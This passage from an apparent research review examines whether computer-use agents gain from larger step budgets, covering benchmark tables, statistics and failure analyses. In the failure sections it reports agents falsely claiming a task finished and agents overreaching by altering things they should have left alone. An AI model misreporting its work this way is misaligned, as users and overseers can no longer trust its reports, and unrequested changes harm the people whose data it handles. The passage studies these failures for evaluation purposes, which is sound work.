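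A better harness can also raise success while shortening runs. *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a phone-operating agent that keeps notes on the current task and a "playbook" of what it learned about app interfaces from earlier tasks. The paper compares it with a simpler agent that uses the same underlying models.

On MobileWorld, a set of 161 phone tasks, the new harness raised the success rate of Google's small Gemma 4 model from 14.3% to 28.0% and shortened its average run from 45.6 steps to 34.0. With the stronger Gemini 3.6 Flash, the harness also shortened runs, from 21.7 steps to 20.4, but the success rate fell from 62.7% to 59.6%. The researchers suspect that the playbook discouraged useful exploration. If so, some steps that looked wasteful were helping the model succeed.

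On AndroidWorld, an easier benchmark of 116 phone tasks, the same harness with Gemini 3 Flash completed 75.9% within the standard step budget. Continuing the 28 failed runs could add at most 24 percentage points. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the researchers identify 13 hard-to-complete tasks where rigid or mistaken grading is part of the problem. Extra steps don't help when the grader rejects a task the agent has already completed.

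### The experiments side by side

This table lists the capped share at the lower cap first, then at the higher cap. Where only the average run length is available, the table gives the largest share at the higher cap that is consistent with that average. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Caps compared | Success | Capped runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLASHarness, Claude Opus 5 | 600 | 20 and 40 steps | 25.2% to 27.0% | 0.5%, then 0% |
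| CLASHarness, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 600 | 20 and 40 steps | 3.0% to 13.0% | 89.2%, then 44.0% |
| CLASHarness, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 600 | 20 and 60 steps | 12.8% to 30.7% | 66.8%, then 3.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 108 | 150 and 500 steps | Flat at 13–14% | At most 19% at 500 |
| CUA-World-Long, Gemini 3 Flash | 200 | 50 and 100 steps | 2.0% to 2.5% | – |
| CUA-World-Long, Gemini 3 Flash | 200 | 100 and 2,000 steps, with the $5 limit removed | 2.5% to 11.5% | At most 65% at 2,000 |
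| CUA-World-Long, GPT-5.4 | 200 | 500 and 2,000 steps, with the $5 limit removed | 3.0% to 27.5% | At most 12% at 2,000 |
| DeskCraft, Kimi K2.6 | 386 | 100 and 300 steps | 34.3% to 35.7% | – |
| DSAgentBench, probably GPT-4o | 275 | 15 and 50 steps | 24.5% to 25.8% | – |

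## How many tasks and repeats does a flat result need?

A flat result can rule out a large benefit from extra steps, but a small benchmark can easily miss a modest one. Qwen-3.5-9B solved no additional hard Odysseys tasks between steps 100 and 200, but the true gain could still have been up to about four percentage points. The uncertainty is greater when evaluators start fresh runs at the larger cap, because agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

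### What a gain of zero can exclude

Suppose n runs are unfinished at the old cap, and each has the same chance p of succeeding with the extra steps. The probability that none of them succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and it works well when n is above about 30. If the runs have different chances, the limit applies to their average. The runs must be independent, so a website outage that blocked many of them at once would make the limit unreliable.

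Qwen left 75 of its 76 tasks unsolved at step 100 and solved none of them by step 200, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/75, or 4%. However, only runs still active at step 100 could benefit from more steps, and the figures from Jang and colleagues show only that there were between 8 and 75 of these.

| Unsolved runs active at step 100 | Upper limit on each run's chance | Upper limit on the gain in the whole score |
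| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 14% | 3.7 points |
| 40 | 7% | 3.8 points |
| 75 | 4% | 3.9 points |

The limit on the whole score hardly depends on the missing count of active runs. If fewer runs were active, each could have a higher chance of success, but fewer could add to the score. The experiment therefore rules out a gain close to Opus's, which was about 55 points on the same tasks, but Qwen's score was so low (1.3%) that even quadrupling it remains possible.

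The missing number, how many runs were still active at step 100, matters much more for judging Qwen's ability. If there were only eight and none succeeded, each could still have had almost a one-in-three chance of success. Ruling out a chance above 10% takes 29 active runs with no success. Ruling out a chance above 5% takes 59, and above 1% takes 299.

### One task more or less

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, so each is worth 0.93 percentage points. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary with a different set of similar tasks. For a success rate p on N tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/N), which gives 3.2 points for GPT-5.5's score of 13%.

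GPT-5.5 scored about the same with caps of 150, 300 and 500 steps. If each score had come from a different set of 108 tasks, the difference between any two scores would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, and a real gain of five points could easily go unnoticed. All three scores come from the same tasks, which removes some of this uncertainty because a task that is hard at one cap is usually hard at another.

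DSAgentBench has 275 tasks, so each task is worth 0.36 points and a score of 24.5% has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the evaluators started fresh runs for each cap, the 1.3-point gain from raising the cap from 15 to 50 steps could be due to chance.

The result is still informative because so many runs ran out of steps. An appendix by Rahman and colleagues confirms that the model was GPT-4o and reports that about 94% of the runs in their failure analysis used the whole step budget. If the same was true of all its roughly 207 failures, about 195 runs hit the 15-step cap. Only three or four more tasks succeeded at 50 steps, so GPT-4o is a better test of whether extra steps help than its average of ten steps per successful run suggests.

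### Comparing the same tasks

When an evaluator makes fresh runs at two caps, the useful data are the tasks that changed result. A task is gained if the agent fails it at the smaller cap and passes it at the larger one, and lost if the reverse happens. These two invented experiments have 200 tasks each and identical scores:

| | Passed at both caps | Gained | Lost | Failed at both caps | Success rate | McNemar statistic |
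| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 120 | 30% to 35% | 3.3 |
| Experiment 2 | 58 | 12 | 2 | 128 | 30% to 35% | 7.1 |

McNemar's test asks whether gains outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. With b tasks gained and c lost, the statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Experiment 2 passes and experiment 1 doesn't, although both gained five points. Tasks with the same result at both caps don't affect the statistic.

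When few tasks change, an exact version of the test is safer. It requires at least six tasks gained and none lost. Six tasks are 5.6 points on OSWorld 2.0, so one fresh run per task at each cap can't establish a smaller gain there. DSAgentBench's gain of three or four tasks would also fail the test, even if no task was lost.

A nonsignificant test result doesn't show that the curve is flat. Suppose experiment 1 had gained 15 tasks and lost 15. The measured gain would be zero, but its standard error would be about √(b + c)/N, or 2.7 points, so a true gain of up to about five points would still be plausible.

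None of this applies when the evaluator continues the same runs and counts first successes, because any new success must then have come from the extra steps. It is still uncertain how often extra steps would produce a success on other tasks or in other runs. When there are no new successes, the rule of three gives an upper bound on that rate.

Paired tests require results for each task, which papers seldom publish. A public dataset for *OSWorld 2.0* contains 1,835 individual results from eight models or agents under 21 conditions. If those conditions include the different step caps, anyone could count the tasks GPT-5.5 gained and lost between caps.

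### How much agents vary between runs

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran several agents three times on each of 361 OSWorld tasks. The last column below is calculated from their results. The share of tasks whose result changes between two runs must be between one and two times the difference between the other two columns.

| Agent | Average success | Passed all three runs | Tasks that change between two runs |
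| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 9–18% |
| GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness | 57.6% | 45.4% | 12–24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 15–30% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 10–20% |

These changes happened with the same model and tasks, and some remained when the model chose its words without randomness. With that setting, UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 29.0% but passed only 20.5% of the tasks on all three runs.

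The number of tasks that Claude passed in all three runs also fell by 20 when two of the runs included cosmetic changes to the computer, such as a different wallpaper, cursor size and time zone. An evaluator who tests one step cap on a slightly different machine could mistake such a fall for an effect of the budget.

A stable overall score can hide many of these changes. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual interface components such as sliders, ran four models twice on the same 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, scored 52.5% both times, yet about 48 tasks (17.3%) changed result, half from fail to pass and half from pass to fail. If the two runs had used different step caps, the result would have looked flat, but it would also have been compatible with a true gain of nearly five points.

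Some agents' results vary much less between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks, with a 500-step limit. The agent passed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. On average, fewer than one of the 50 tasks would change between two runs. A single comparison is far more reliable for an agent like this, although these tasks were easy for it.

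Scores on long tasks probably vary more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on professional work in business software, and one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs from the same starting state. *SaaS-Bench* reports the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications, where an early decision can change the steps that follow. Budget extensions are most useful on long tasks like these, which may need more repeats than OSWorld's short tasks.

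### Extra steps or an extra attempt?

Rerunning a failed task from the start with a larger step cap gives the agent a second attempt as well as more steps. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 40 tasks and no chance of passing another 60, whatever the cap. It will pass about 20 tasks at 100 steps. If the evaluator reruns the 80 failures at 200 steps and adds any new successes, the agent will pass about ten more. The score will rise from about 20% to about 30% only because the agent had a second attempt.

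Extra attempts can also raise real scores a lot. Agent S3 with GPT-5 passed about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs, compared with an average of 57.6% in the three-run experiment. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested agents that could retry up to five times after being told only that they had failed. Kimi K2.5's average success rate rose from 50.8% to 62.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 70.2% to 73.2%.

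To separate the two effects, the evaluator can run every task several times at both caps and calculate three figures:

- The average success rate at 100 steps.
- The average success rate at 200 steps. The difference from the first figure is the effect of the larger budget.
- The share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in two attempts at 100 steps. The difference from the first figure is the benefit of a second attempt.

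In the example, the first two figures would both be about 20% and the third would be about 30%. Two attempts at 100 steps allow the same total number of steps as one at 200, so the second and third figures also compare two ways of spending the same budget. (A user can only benefit from the second attempt if something can tell which attempt succeeded.)

The number of repeats needed depends on the smallest gain the evaluator wants to detect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. For a given agent and setting, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With the median variation they measured, an evaluator needs about nine full runs of the benchmark per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs, and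 a five-point improvement takes two.

Smaller benchmarks need more repeats. If individual results varied as much on OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks as on those 500 programming tasks, detecting a five-point gain would take about seven runs of the benchmark at each cap. GPT-5.5 costs about $25.50 per task at the 500-step cap, so the 14 runs across both caps would cost up to about $39,000. Detecting a two-point gain would take about 41 runs at each cap.

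### When is a curve flat?

The table shows the largest gains compatible with four of the flattest published results, using one-sided 95% limits. Where it's unclear whether evaluators continued the same runs or started fresh ones, the table covers both cases. The figures for fresh runs assume that 17.3% of tasks change result by chance, as in *ComponentBench*.

| Model and tasks | Caps compared | Measured gain | Largest plausible gain, same runs continued | Largest plausible gain, fresh runs |
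| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, 76 hard Odysseys tasks | 100 and 200 steps | 0 | 3.9 points | – |
| Kimi K2.6, 386 DeskCraft tasks | 100 and 300 steps | 1.4 points | 2.7 points | – |
| GPT-4o, 275 DSAgentBench tasks | 15 and 50 steps | 1.3 points | 3.3 points | 5.4 points |
| GPT-5.5, 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks | 150 and 500 steps | About 0 | 2.7 points | 6.6 points |

All four results rule out gains as large as Opus's on Odysseys. Whether the results count as flat depends on how small a gain would matter, which evaluators should decide before they see the curve. Otherwise they may pick out a stretch that happens to be level, such as Gemini 3 Flash's results between 50 and 100 steps on CUA-World-Long.

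Suppose a gain of less than three points wouldn't affect anyone's choice of agent or budget. If the evaluator continues the same runs, about 100 tasks with no new successes are enough to call the score flat. With fresh runs and the same 17.3% rate of chance changes, the evaluator needs about 520 pairs of runs, such as five runs at each cap on 108 tasks, and the measured gain must also be almost zero.

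To claim that the agent can't use extra steps, the evaluator also needs enough unsolved runs that were still active at the old cap. For example, it takes 59 such runs to rule out an average chance of success above 5%.

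## What do agents do with steps that bring no success?

A flat result can show that extra steps rarely lead to success, but an evaluator has to examine the runs to find out why. Some agents repeat actions that change nothing, as Qwen did when it kept switching tabs on Odysseys. Others continue after an error, such as misreading a rule or choosing the wrong product. Many stop early because they treat the task as finished. More steps can't help an agent that has already stopped, and they help the others only if the agent breaks out of its loop or detects its mistake.

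### How nine browser agents failed

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counted these behaviours on 519 tasks across seven self-hosted websites. Each agent attempted every task once on the normal site and once with an added obstacle, such as near-identical products or a success message for a change that the server never made. An attempt passed only if the site's stored data was correct at the end. People could usually get round the obstacles, but their first-attempt pass rate still fell by 10.0 points on a subset of 140 tasks. The pass rates of six agents that read web pages as text fell by an average of 22.9 points on the full set.

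Three more agents saw only screenshots. The nine agents failed 3,469 runs with obstacles, and the researchers used fixed rules to sort 3,037 of these failures into three classes:

- Mistaken belief: the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing.
- Action failure: the run ended without such a declaration, nearly always with at least five identical actions in a row at some point.
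- Overreach: the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone.

The percentages below are shares of the classified failures. The last column is the number of failures implied by each agent's pass rate, minus the number classified.

| Agent | Classified failures | Mistaken belief | Action failure | Overreach | Unclassified failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
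| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 288 | 70.8% | 3.1% | 26.0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text | 298 | 73.5% | 2.3% | 24.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, text | 337 | 76.9% | 1.8% | 21.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, text | 440 | 82.7% | 2.3% | 15.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 245 | 61.6% | 24.5% | 13.9% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, text | 233 | 78.5% | 16.7% | 4.7% | 140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 439 | 28.0% | 71.8% | 0.2% | 12 |
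| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 361 | 66.2% | 33.2% | 0.6% | 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 396 | 36.6% | 62.6% | 0.8% | 41 |

Mistaken beliefs account for 75% of the text-based agents' classified failures. With screenshots alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 failed mainly through retry loops (72% and 63%), while GPT-5.4 still failed mainly through mistaken beliefs. The same model can therefore fail in different ways depending on its input.

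### Stopping too soon

In one of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return a purchase. It submitted the return, received a forged success message and declared the task finished at step 5 of a possible 40, without checking the order's status. Yin and colleagues conclude that a longer step budget is "unlikely to help" the text-based agents, because they already end their own runs.

That is convincing for the Gemini and GPT agents, which ended 99–100% of their runs with a declaration, but less so for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which ended only about 65% that way. All 250 unclassified failures of text-based agents came from these two models. The step cap ended at most 27 of them, so the time limit of 10 to 20 minutes probably ended most of them. More time might have helped those runs, but more steps alone wouldn't have.

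The researchers tested this on a small scale by repeating 36 failed Opus runs that had hit the 40-action cap, with new limits of 60 actions and 40 minutes. Of the new runs, 31 used more than 40 actions, but 28 of the 36 still failed. At least three of the eight successes needed more than 40 actions. The other five may have been due to luck on a second attempt. So 20 more actions didn't fix most of the capped failures, although the experiment doesn't show what a much larger budget would have done.

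Even an agent that solves most of its tasks can fail mainly because it stops too soon. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus on 361 OSWorld tasks with a 100-step cap. The agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success on 64 of them. Only six of the failures used all 100 steps, so removing the cap could have raised the success rate from 80.3% to 82.0% at most.

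The agent often wrote that something was wrong. Its reasoning included phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" in 59 of the 71 failed runs, compared with 131 of the 290 successful runs. Its claims of success were correct 88% of the time within the first ten steps, but only 41% of the time after fifty. In some runs, the agent may have given up on a difficult task and called it done. A larger step budget wouldn't prevent this unless it also changed when the agent gave up.

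An agent can be one click from success and still gain nothing from a larger step budget. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tests whether agents can operate desktop programs for blind users, describes an agent that was asked to save a Word file as a PDF. It found the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. If an agent treats such a task as complete, it won't use extra steps to finish it.

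### Repeating without progress

An agent that repeats itself may use any extra steps to repeat the same action. In one example from *CANDID* (2026), an agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty. Doubling the step cap would probably just produce twice as many keystrokes.

Whether a loop lasts depends on how likely the agent is to try something else. If it has a fixed chance e of leaving the loop at each step, its chance of leaving within k more steps is

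1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If an agent stuck in a loop has a 2% chance of escaping at each step (e), 100 extra steps give it an 87% chance of escaping, but only about a 10% chance if e is 0.1%. An agent that escapes still needs enough steps to complete the task, and it may fall into another loop.

Agents in loops often have alternatives. When *CANDID* sampled four actions from the same point in a repetitive run, all four differed in 47.7% of cases and all four were identical in only 8.4%. One alternative to repeating the useless Ctrl+V was to type the web address directly. But a different action isn't necessarily useful, and two clicks a few pixels apart may count as different. Still, a loop doesn't prove that the model can't produce a better action, so repetition is weaker evidence of a capability limit.

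The software around the model can cause loops too. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found faulty or missing progress checks in 65% of 40 open-source applications that let agents operate graphical interfaces.

Counting repeated actions is also an imperfect way to find loops. Under Yin and colleagues' rule, an agent that clicks "next month" five times in a calendar could count as looping, even though each click brings it closer to the right date. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which compares two consecutive groups of steps and counts the second as a loop only if it repeats the first with no observable progress. Comparing groups also catches an agent that alternates between two tabs without taking the same action twice in a row.

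An agent can also repeat a step after completing the task. In *Are We There Yet?*, one agent added a new sheet to an Excel file as requested, then kept adding sheets instead of declaring the task done. A larger step budget could only have made this result worse. Across all the models in the study, agents stopped too early, repeated themselves or continued without making a meaningful change in 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts (19.1%).

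### Working from a mistaken belief

Mistaken beliefs are harder to spot, because each action can look sensible. In one of the altered shopping tasks, Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value item among five-star products. It sorted the products correctly but chose a near-identical decoy at step 6. That one mistake made the remaining steps useless. Opus 4.7 added the decoy to the basket, checked out, and announced at step 14 that it had ordered the right product.

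*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* calls this pattern "silent semantic drift". Extra steps help only if the agent finds evidence of the mistake, accepts it, and has enough steps left to redo the work. An agent that never checks its earlier choices will use the extra steps to build on them.

Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that correctly carried out its plan for editing a document, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers gave the same agent content that matched the grader's requirements, it scored 0.99 in 32 steps. The agent could operate the editor and had plenty of steps, but it had the wrong idea of what the document should look like.

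*OSWorld 2.0* found similar failures in much longer tasks. In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the rules, budget and approved vendors while agents were working, but they often kept to their original plan. In an expenses task, an agent read the policy, compared receipts with bank records and submitted the claim, but never checked that every field and attachment was right. Agents also lost exact amounts and other details they had read hundreds of steps earlier.

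The researchers divided the agents' runs into five-step segments and labelled what each agent was doing. Recovering from mistakes and repairing earlier work together made up less than 7% of each model's activity. If an agent spent 350 extra steps in the same way, fewer than 25 would go to fixing its mistakes. These agents completed few of the tasks and left many errors uncorrected, so the low share more likely means that they didn't notice their errors or didn't act on them. Without that evidence, a low share wouldn't show a lack of ability, since a good agent may make few mistakes and fix them quickly.

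Some agents tried to repair their work but failed. In a task that required rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adjusting its model of the part but never got the geometry exactly right. Unlike an agent that presses the same key repeatedly, it was changing the result. More steps could have helped if the changes were bringing the part closer to the target, but the researchers say the work "does not converge".

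### The longest tasks

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the 137- to 163-minute tasks, and none completed a longer one. *OSWorld 2.0* treats task length as a hard limit for current agents and attributes this limit to errors that build up as agents track information across applications.

The 500-step cap may also have contributed to the failures. Every task that takes a person over two hours averaged at least 150 steps per run, and 43% of these tasks averaged between 301 and 450 steps across agents. With averages that high, some runs probably reached the cap. The lost constraints and missing checks are evidence of a capability limit, but only longer runs on these tasks could show whether an agent would eventually finish any of them.

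### Long failed runs

Failed runs are often much longer than successful ones. In tests of two small open-weight models in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, failed runs took 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones with EvoCUA-8B and 2.5 times as many with Qwen3-VL-8B. Kumar and colleagues found a ratio of 2.4 for their stronger agent. A long failed run doesn't necessarily mean the agent was close to finishing.

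Failed runs can be much longer than successful ones even when the agent makes no progress in the extra steps, partly because of how runs end. A successful run usually stops soon after the agent finishes the task, while a failed run can continue to the cap. Suppose an agent either succeeds in 15 steps or gets stuck and uses all 50. Its failed runs will be 3.3 times as long as its successful ones, even if it makes no progress after step 10. Raising the cap to 100 would double that ratio without bringing the agent any closer to success.

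Harder tasks tend to take more steps and fail more often, so failed and successful runs tend to come from different tasks. It is fairer to compare a failed run with successful runs on the same task. If other attempts usually succeed in about 40 steps, an agent that fails after 100 probably had enough steps for the task, though it may have needed more to recover from a mistake.

EvoCUA-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B also repeated actions far more in their failed runs, which suggests that many of the extra steps were wasted. Many of those runs still ended with the agent declaring the task done. But long failures aren't unique to weak agents. When the people tested by Yin and colleagues repeated a task with an obstacle, their failed attempts contained about 25 more clicks, keystrokes and other browser events than their successful ones. A long run is a sign of difficulty, but it doesn't show whether more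 time would have solved the problem.

### Leaving the path and returning

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines runs step by step. Its benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten phone apps and a cap of 15 actions. The researchers mapped each app's screens and the actions that lead from one to another. An AI evaluator then used the app's map and a video of the run to label each step as a step on the path to the goal, a step off the path, a return to it, or no meaningful change.

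Eleven models attempted every task with detailed and with brief instructions, for a total of 3,718 runs. The ranges below cover both kinds of instructions.

| Measure | Successful runs | Failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of steps that went off the path | 9–14% | 31–36% |
| Runs that contained a loop | 21–27% | 65% |
| Share of steps spent in loops, in runs that had one | 43–48% | 61–64% |
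| Recovery score | 0.64–0.73 | 0.57–0.59 |

Each time an agent leaves the path, it gets 1/L if it returns after L steps and zero if it never returns, so a return after four steps gets 0.25. The recovery score is the average over all the times that agents left the path.

Loops and detours are clearly associated with failure, but they don't mean a run will fail, since 51% of successful runs, hundreds in total, contained at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest recovery score. It left the path less often than most models, so the mistakes it did make may have been unusually hard to recover from.

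Returning to the path helps, but often isn't enough. In a comparison that matched runs by task, instructions and earlier progress, agents succeeded 25.9% of the time if they returned within three steps and 12.8% if they didn't. Of the 1,301 runs that recovered from every detour, only 408 succeeded. Some of the others may have used up their 15 actions before finishing. Zhang and colleagues didn't raise this limit, but a run that had just returned to the path when it reached the limit would be a better candidate for extra actions than one that was still looping.

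### Was a capped run advancing or stalled?

Someone reading the logs of a capped run can start by counting the requirements the agent had met at different points. Let m(t) be the number met by step t, B the cap, and w the number of final steps to examine. The recent progress is

m(B) − m(B − w)

If the result is above zero, the run was probably advancing. If it is zero, the reader needs to check whether the agent was stuck or was doing useful work that hadn't yet completed a requirement. If it is negative, the agent undid some of its earlier work.

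The window w has to be long enough, because even a productive agent may go many steps without completing a requirement. On Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 1.06% of the requirements per step and tasks averaged 6.1 requirements, so it completed about one requirement every 15 or 16 steps. If an agent completes requirements at random moments but at a steady average rate, a window three times as long as the average gap between completions will contain no progress only about 5% of the time. For Opus on Odysseys, that window would be about 45 steps.

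OSWorld 2.0 needs a longer window despite its more detailed scoring. Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, earned 49.1% of the available credit in an average of 318 steps. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, so it passed roughly one every 24 steps, and a suitable window would be about 70 steps. On either benchmark, a ten-step window would wrongly label many productive runs as stalled.

Real progress isn't this steady. An agent may spend 80 steps collecting information and then meet four requirements at once when it writes the report. The reader should therefore also look at files, form entries and newly opened pages:

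| Requirements met in the window | What the agent was doing | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one more | Adding to correct work | Advancing |
| None | Collecting new information that the task needs | Unclear |
| None | Returning to the same screens and repeating actions | Stalled in a loop |
| None | Adding work based on a wrong fact or choice | Stalled by a mistaken belief |
| Fewer than before | Overwriting or deleting correct work | Going backwards |

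Action counts alone aren't enough to explain unsuccessful steps. Kumar and colleagues found that signals such as repetition and run length could show that a run was going wrong, but not reliably why. A reader therefore also needs evidence from milestones or the state of the files. They need the task description too, because opening ten similar pages may be essential for one task and a waste of time for another.

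A run that is making progress can still fail if the hardest requirements come last. *OSWorld 2.0* marks a difficulty as "untested" if, for instance, the agent never reached it. When an agent runs out of steps before the hard part of a task, its failure isn't evidence that it couldn't have done that part.

The evaluator can test the labels by extending a random sample of runs from each group. Take agent B from the earlier example, with 20 successes and 70 capped failures in 100 runs. Suppose a reader labels 30 of the capped runs as advancing and 40 as stalled, without knowing how any extension turned out. The evaluator then continues ten runs from each group until they end, and six of the advancing runs and one of the stalled runs succeed. The estimated eventual success rate is

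(20 + 30 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1)/100 = 42%

Ten runs per group give only a rough estimate, but it is far more useful than the original range of 20% to 90%. If the two groups had succeeded equally often in a larger sample, the labels would not predict success, and the evaluator would need a better way to judge progress.

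## Could a flat curve come from something other than the model's ability?

A flat curve can show that an agent gains little from more steps. It doesn't establish that the agent's model can't do the tasks, because the harness, the grader and the tasks themselves also shape the curve. In one experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, doubling the step cap raised the success rate by 5.6 points with one version of a harness and by only 1.3 points with another.

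### The strongest case for a capability limit

Suppose agent D attempts 100 tasks with a cap of 200 steps. By step 100, it has completed 30 tasks and ended 10 runs in failure, while 60 runs are still going. None of the 60 succeeds by step 200. The agent ends 55 of them itself, and 5 hit the cap. The success rate stays at 30%, with an upper bound of 35% if all 5 capped runs would have succeeded with more steps. According to the logs, most of the 60 runs were looping or building on a mistaken belief before step 100.

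More steps alone would do little for agent D. None of its 60 active runs succeeded, so the average chance that 100 extra steps would make a run succeed is probably below 5%. Even an unlimited budget could add only five points. Its failures therefore count as a capability limit, at least in this harness.

Papers often attribute a flat curve to the model, as Jang and colleagues did on Odysseys and Lai and colleagues did with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those claims need evidence that nothing else in the setup limited the agent.

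### The same model in another harness

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) defines the model as the language model alone, which can't act or remember anything between calls. An agent is the model and its harness together, so extending the step budget measures both.

Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified in Anthropic's own agent and 93.5% in Huawei's openJiuwen harness, according to *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*. Both had a 100-step cap, although openJiuwen's covers only some kinds of action. The gap was 20.8 points on operating-system tasks but only 0.1 points on Chrome tasks. The model completed all 24 operating-system tasks in openJiuwen, but an evaluator who saw it fail one in Anthropic's agent might have blamed the model.

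Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, tested which parts of a harness make a difference. Their harness, VLAA-GUI, adds three parts to an ordinary agent:

- A completion check. The agent turns the task into conditions that it can see on the screen, such as a saved file in a folder. When it wants to stop, a separate model call has to confirm every condition, or the run continues.
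- A loop breaker. If the same action has no visible effect twice, the agent has to try another kind of action, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click. If the same screen comes up three times without progress, the agent has to change its whole approach. A separate model call also reviews the recent steps after every action and can order a change.
- A search tool, which returns written instructions for an unfamiliar program.

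The researchers removed one part at a time and ran two models on 361 OSWorld tasks:

| Version of the harness | Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 100 steps | Gain | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | 100 steps | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 63.14% | 68.77% | 5.63 | 71.11% | 71.67% | 0.56 |
| No completion check | 66.00% | 67.34% | 1.34 | 68.53% | 68.81% | 0.28 |
| No loop breaker | 58.90% | 66.95% | 8.05 | 69.67% | 71.63% | 1.96 |
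| No search tool | 62.54% | 65.82% | 3.28 | 68.92% | 70.04% | 1.12 |

Without the completion check, Gemini 3 Flash's curve looks nearly flat, apparently because most of its failed runs ended in a false claim of success rather than at the step cap. At 50 steps, the check cut false claims from 97 to 72, but other failures rose from about 24 to about 65. Most of those 65 or so runs were probably still going at the cap, and another 50 steps then raised the success rate. If every failure without a false claim hit the cap, the upper bound at 50 steps was 73% without the check and 80% with it.

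The difference between the two gains is less certain than the change in endings. If Gemini's results vary between runs as much as those in *ComponentBench*, the 4.3-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points.

A good harness can also flatten a curve by raising scores at low step caps. Gemini 3 Flash had its steepest curve without the loop breaker, probably because loops used up steps it needed under the 50-step cap. Sonnet 4.6 gained less than two points in all four versions of the harness, which is better evidence of a limit in the model than a flat curve in one harness. However, the versions share most of their design, so the harness could still be the cause.

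Han and colleagues found that weaker models benefit more from loop detection, and the scores mostly support this when the step budget is large enough. At 100 steps, the loop breaker added 1.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash and almost nothing for Sonnet 4.6, and the search tool added 3.0 points for Gemini and 1.6 for Sonnet. The completion check helped Sonnet more, adding 2.9 points compared with 1.4 for Gemini. At 15 steps, each of these parts lowered Gemini's score by 6 to 11 points because it used steps the agent needed for the task.

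The completion check and the loop review used the same model as the agent, so any gain from them came from an ability the model already had. The search tool used Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a different model supplies the missing knowledge, success doesn't show that the original model could have done the task without that help.

### Missing instructions

An agent may also fail to use extra time because nobody has told it how the software works. Wiedmann and colleagues tested this on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. Their agents had to find and run a suitable specialist program. The researchers varied the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), the model, the information in the prompt and two other settings, and ran each configuration five times.

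For the largest of three Qwen models, more time raised both the share of runs that finished and their average score. With more time, the two smaller models finished more often but scored lower. The effect of more time also depended on how much information the agents had. Agents with little information finished more often but scored no higher, while agents that knew how to load and call the right program improved on both measures.

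The scores cover only runs that finished, so weak late finishers could have pulled the averages down. But the pattern largely held when Wiedmann and colleagues compared only configurations that finished under every time limit. Whether time or information matters more also depends on the model. Information had the largest effect on scores for the Qwen models, but time mattered more for Claude Sonnet 5.

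### Agents that stop too soon

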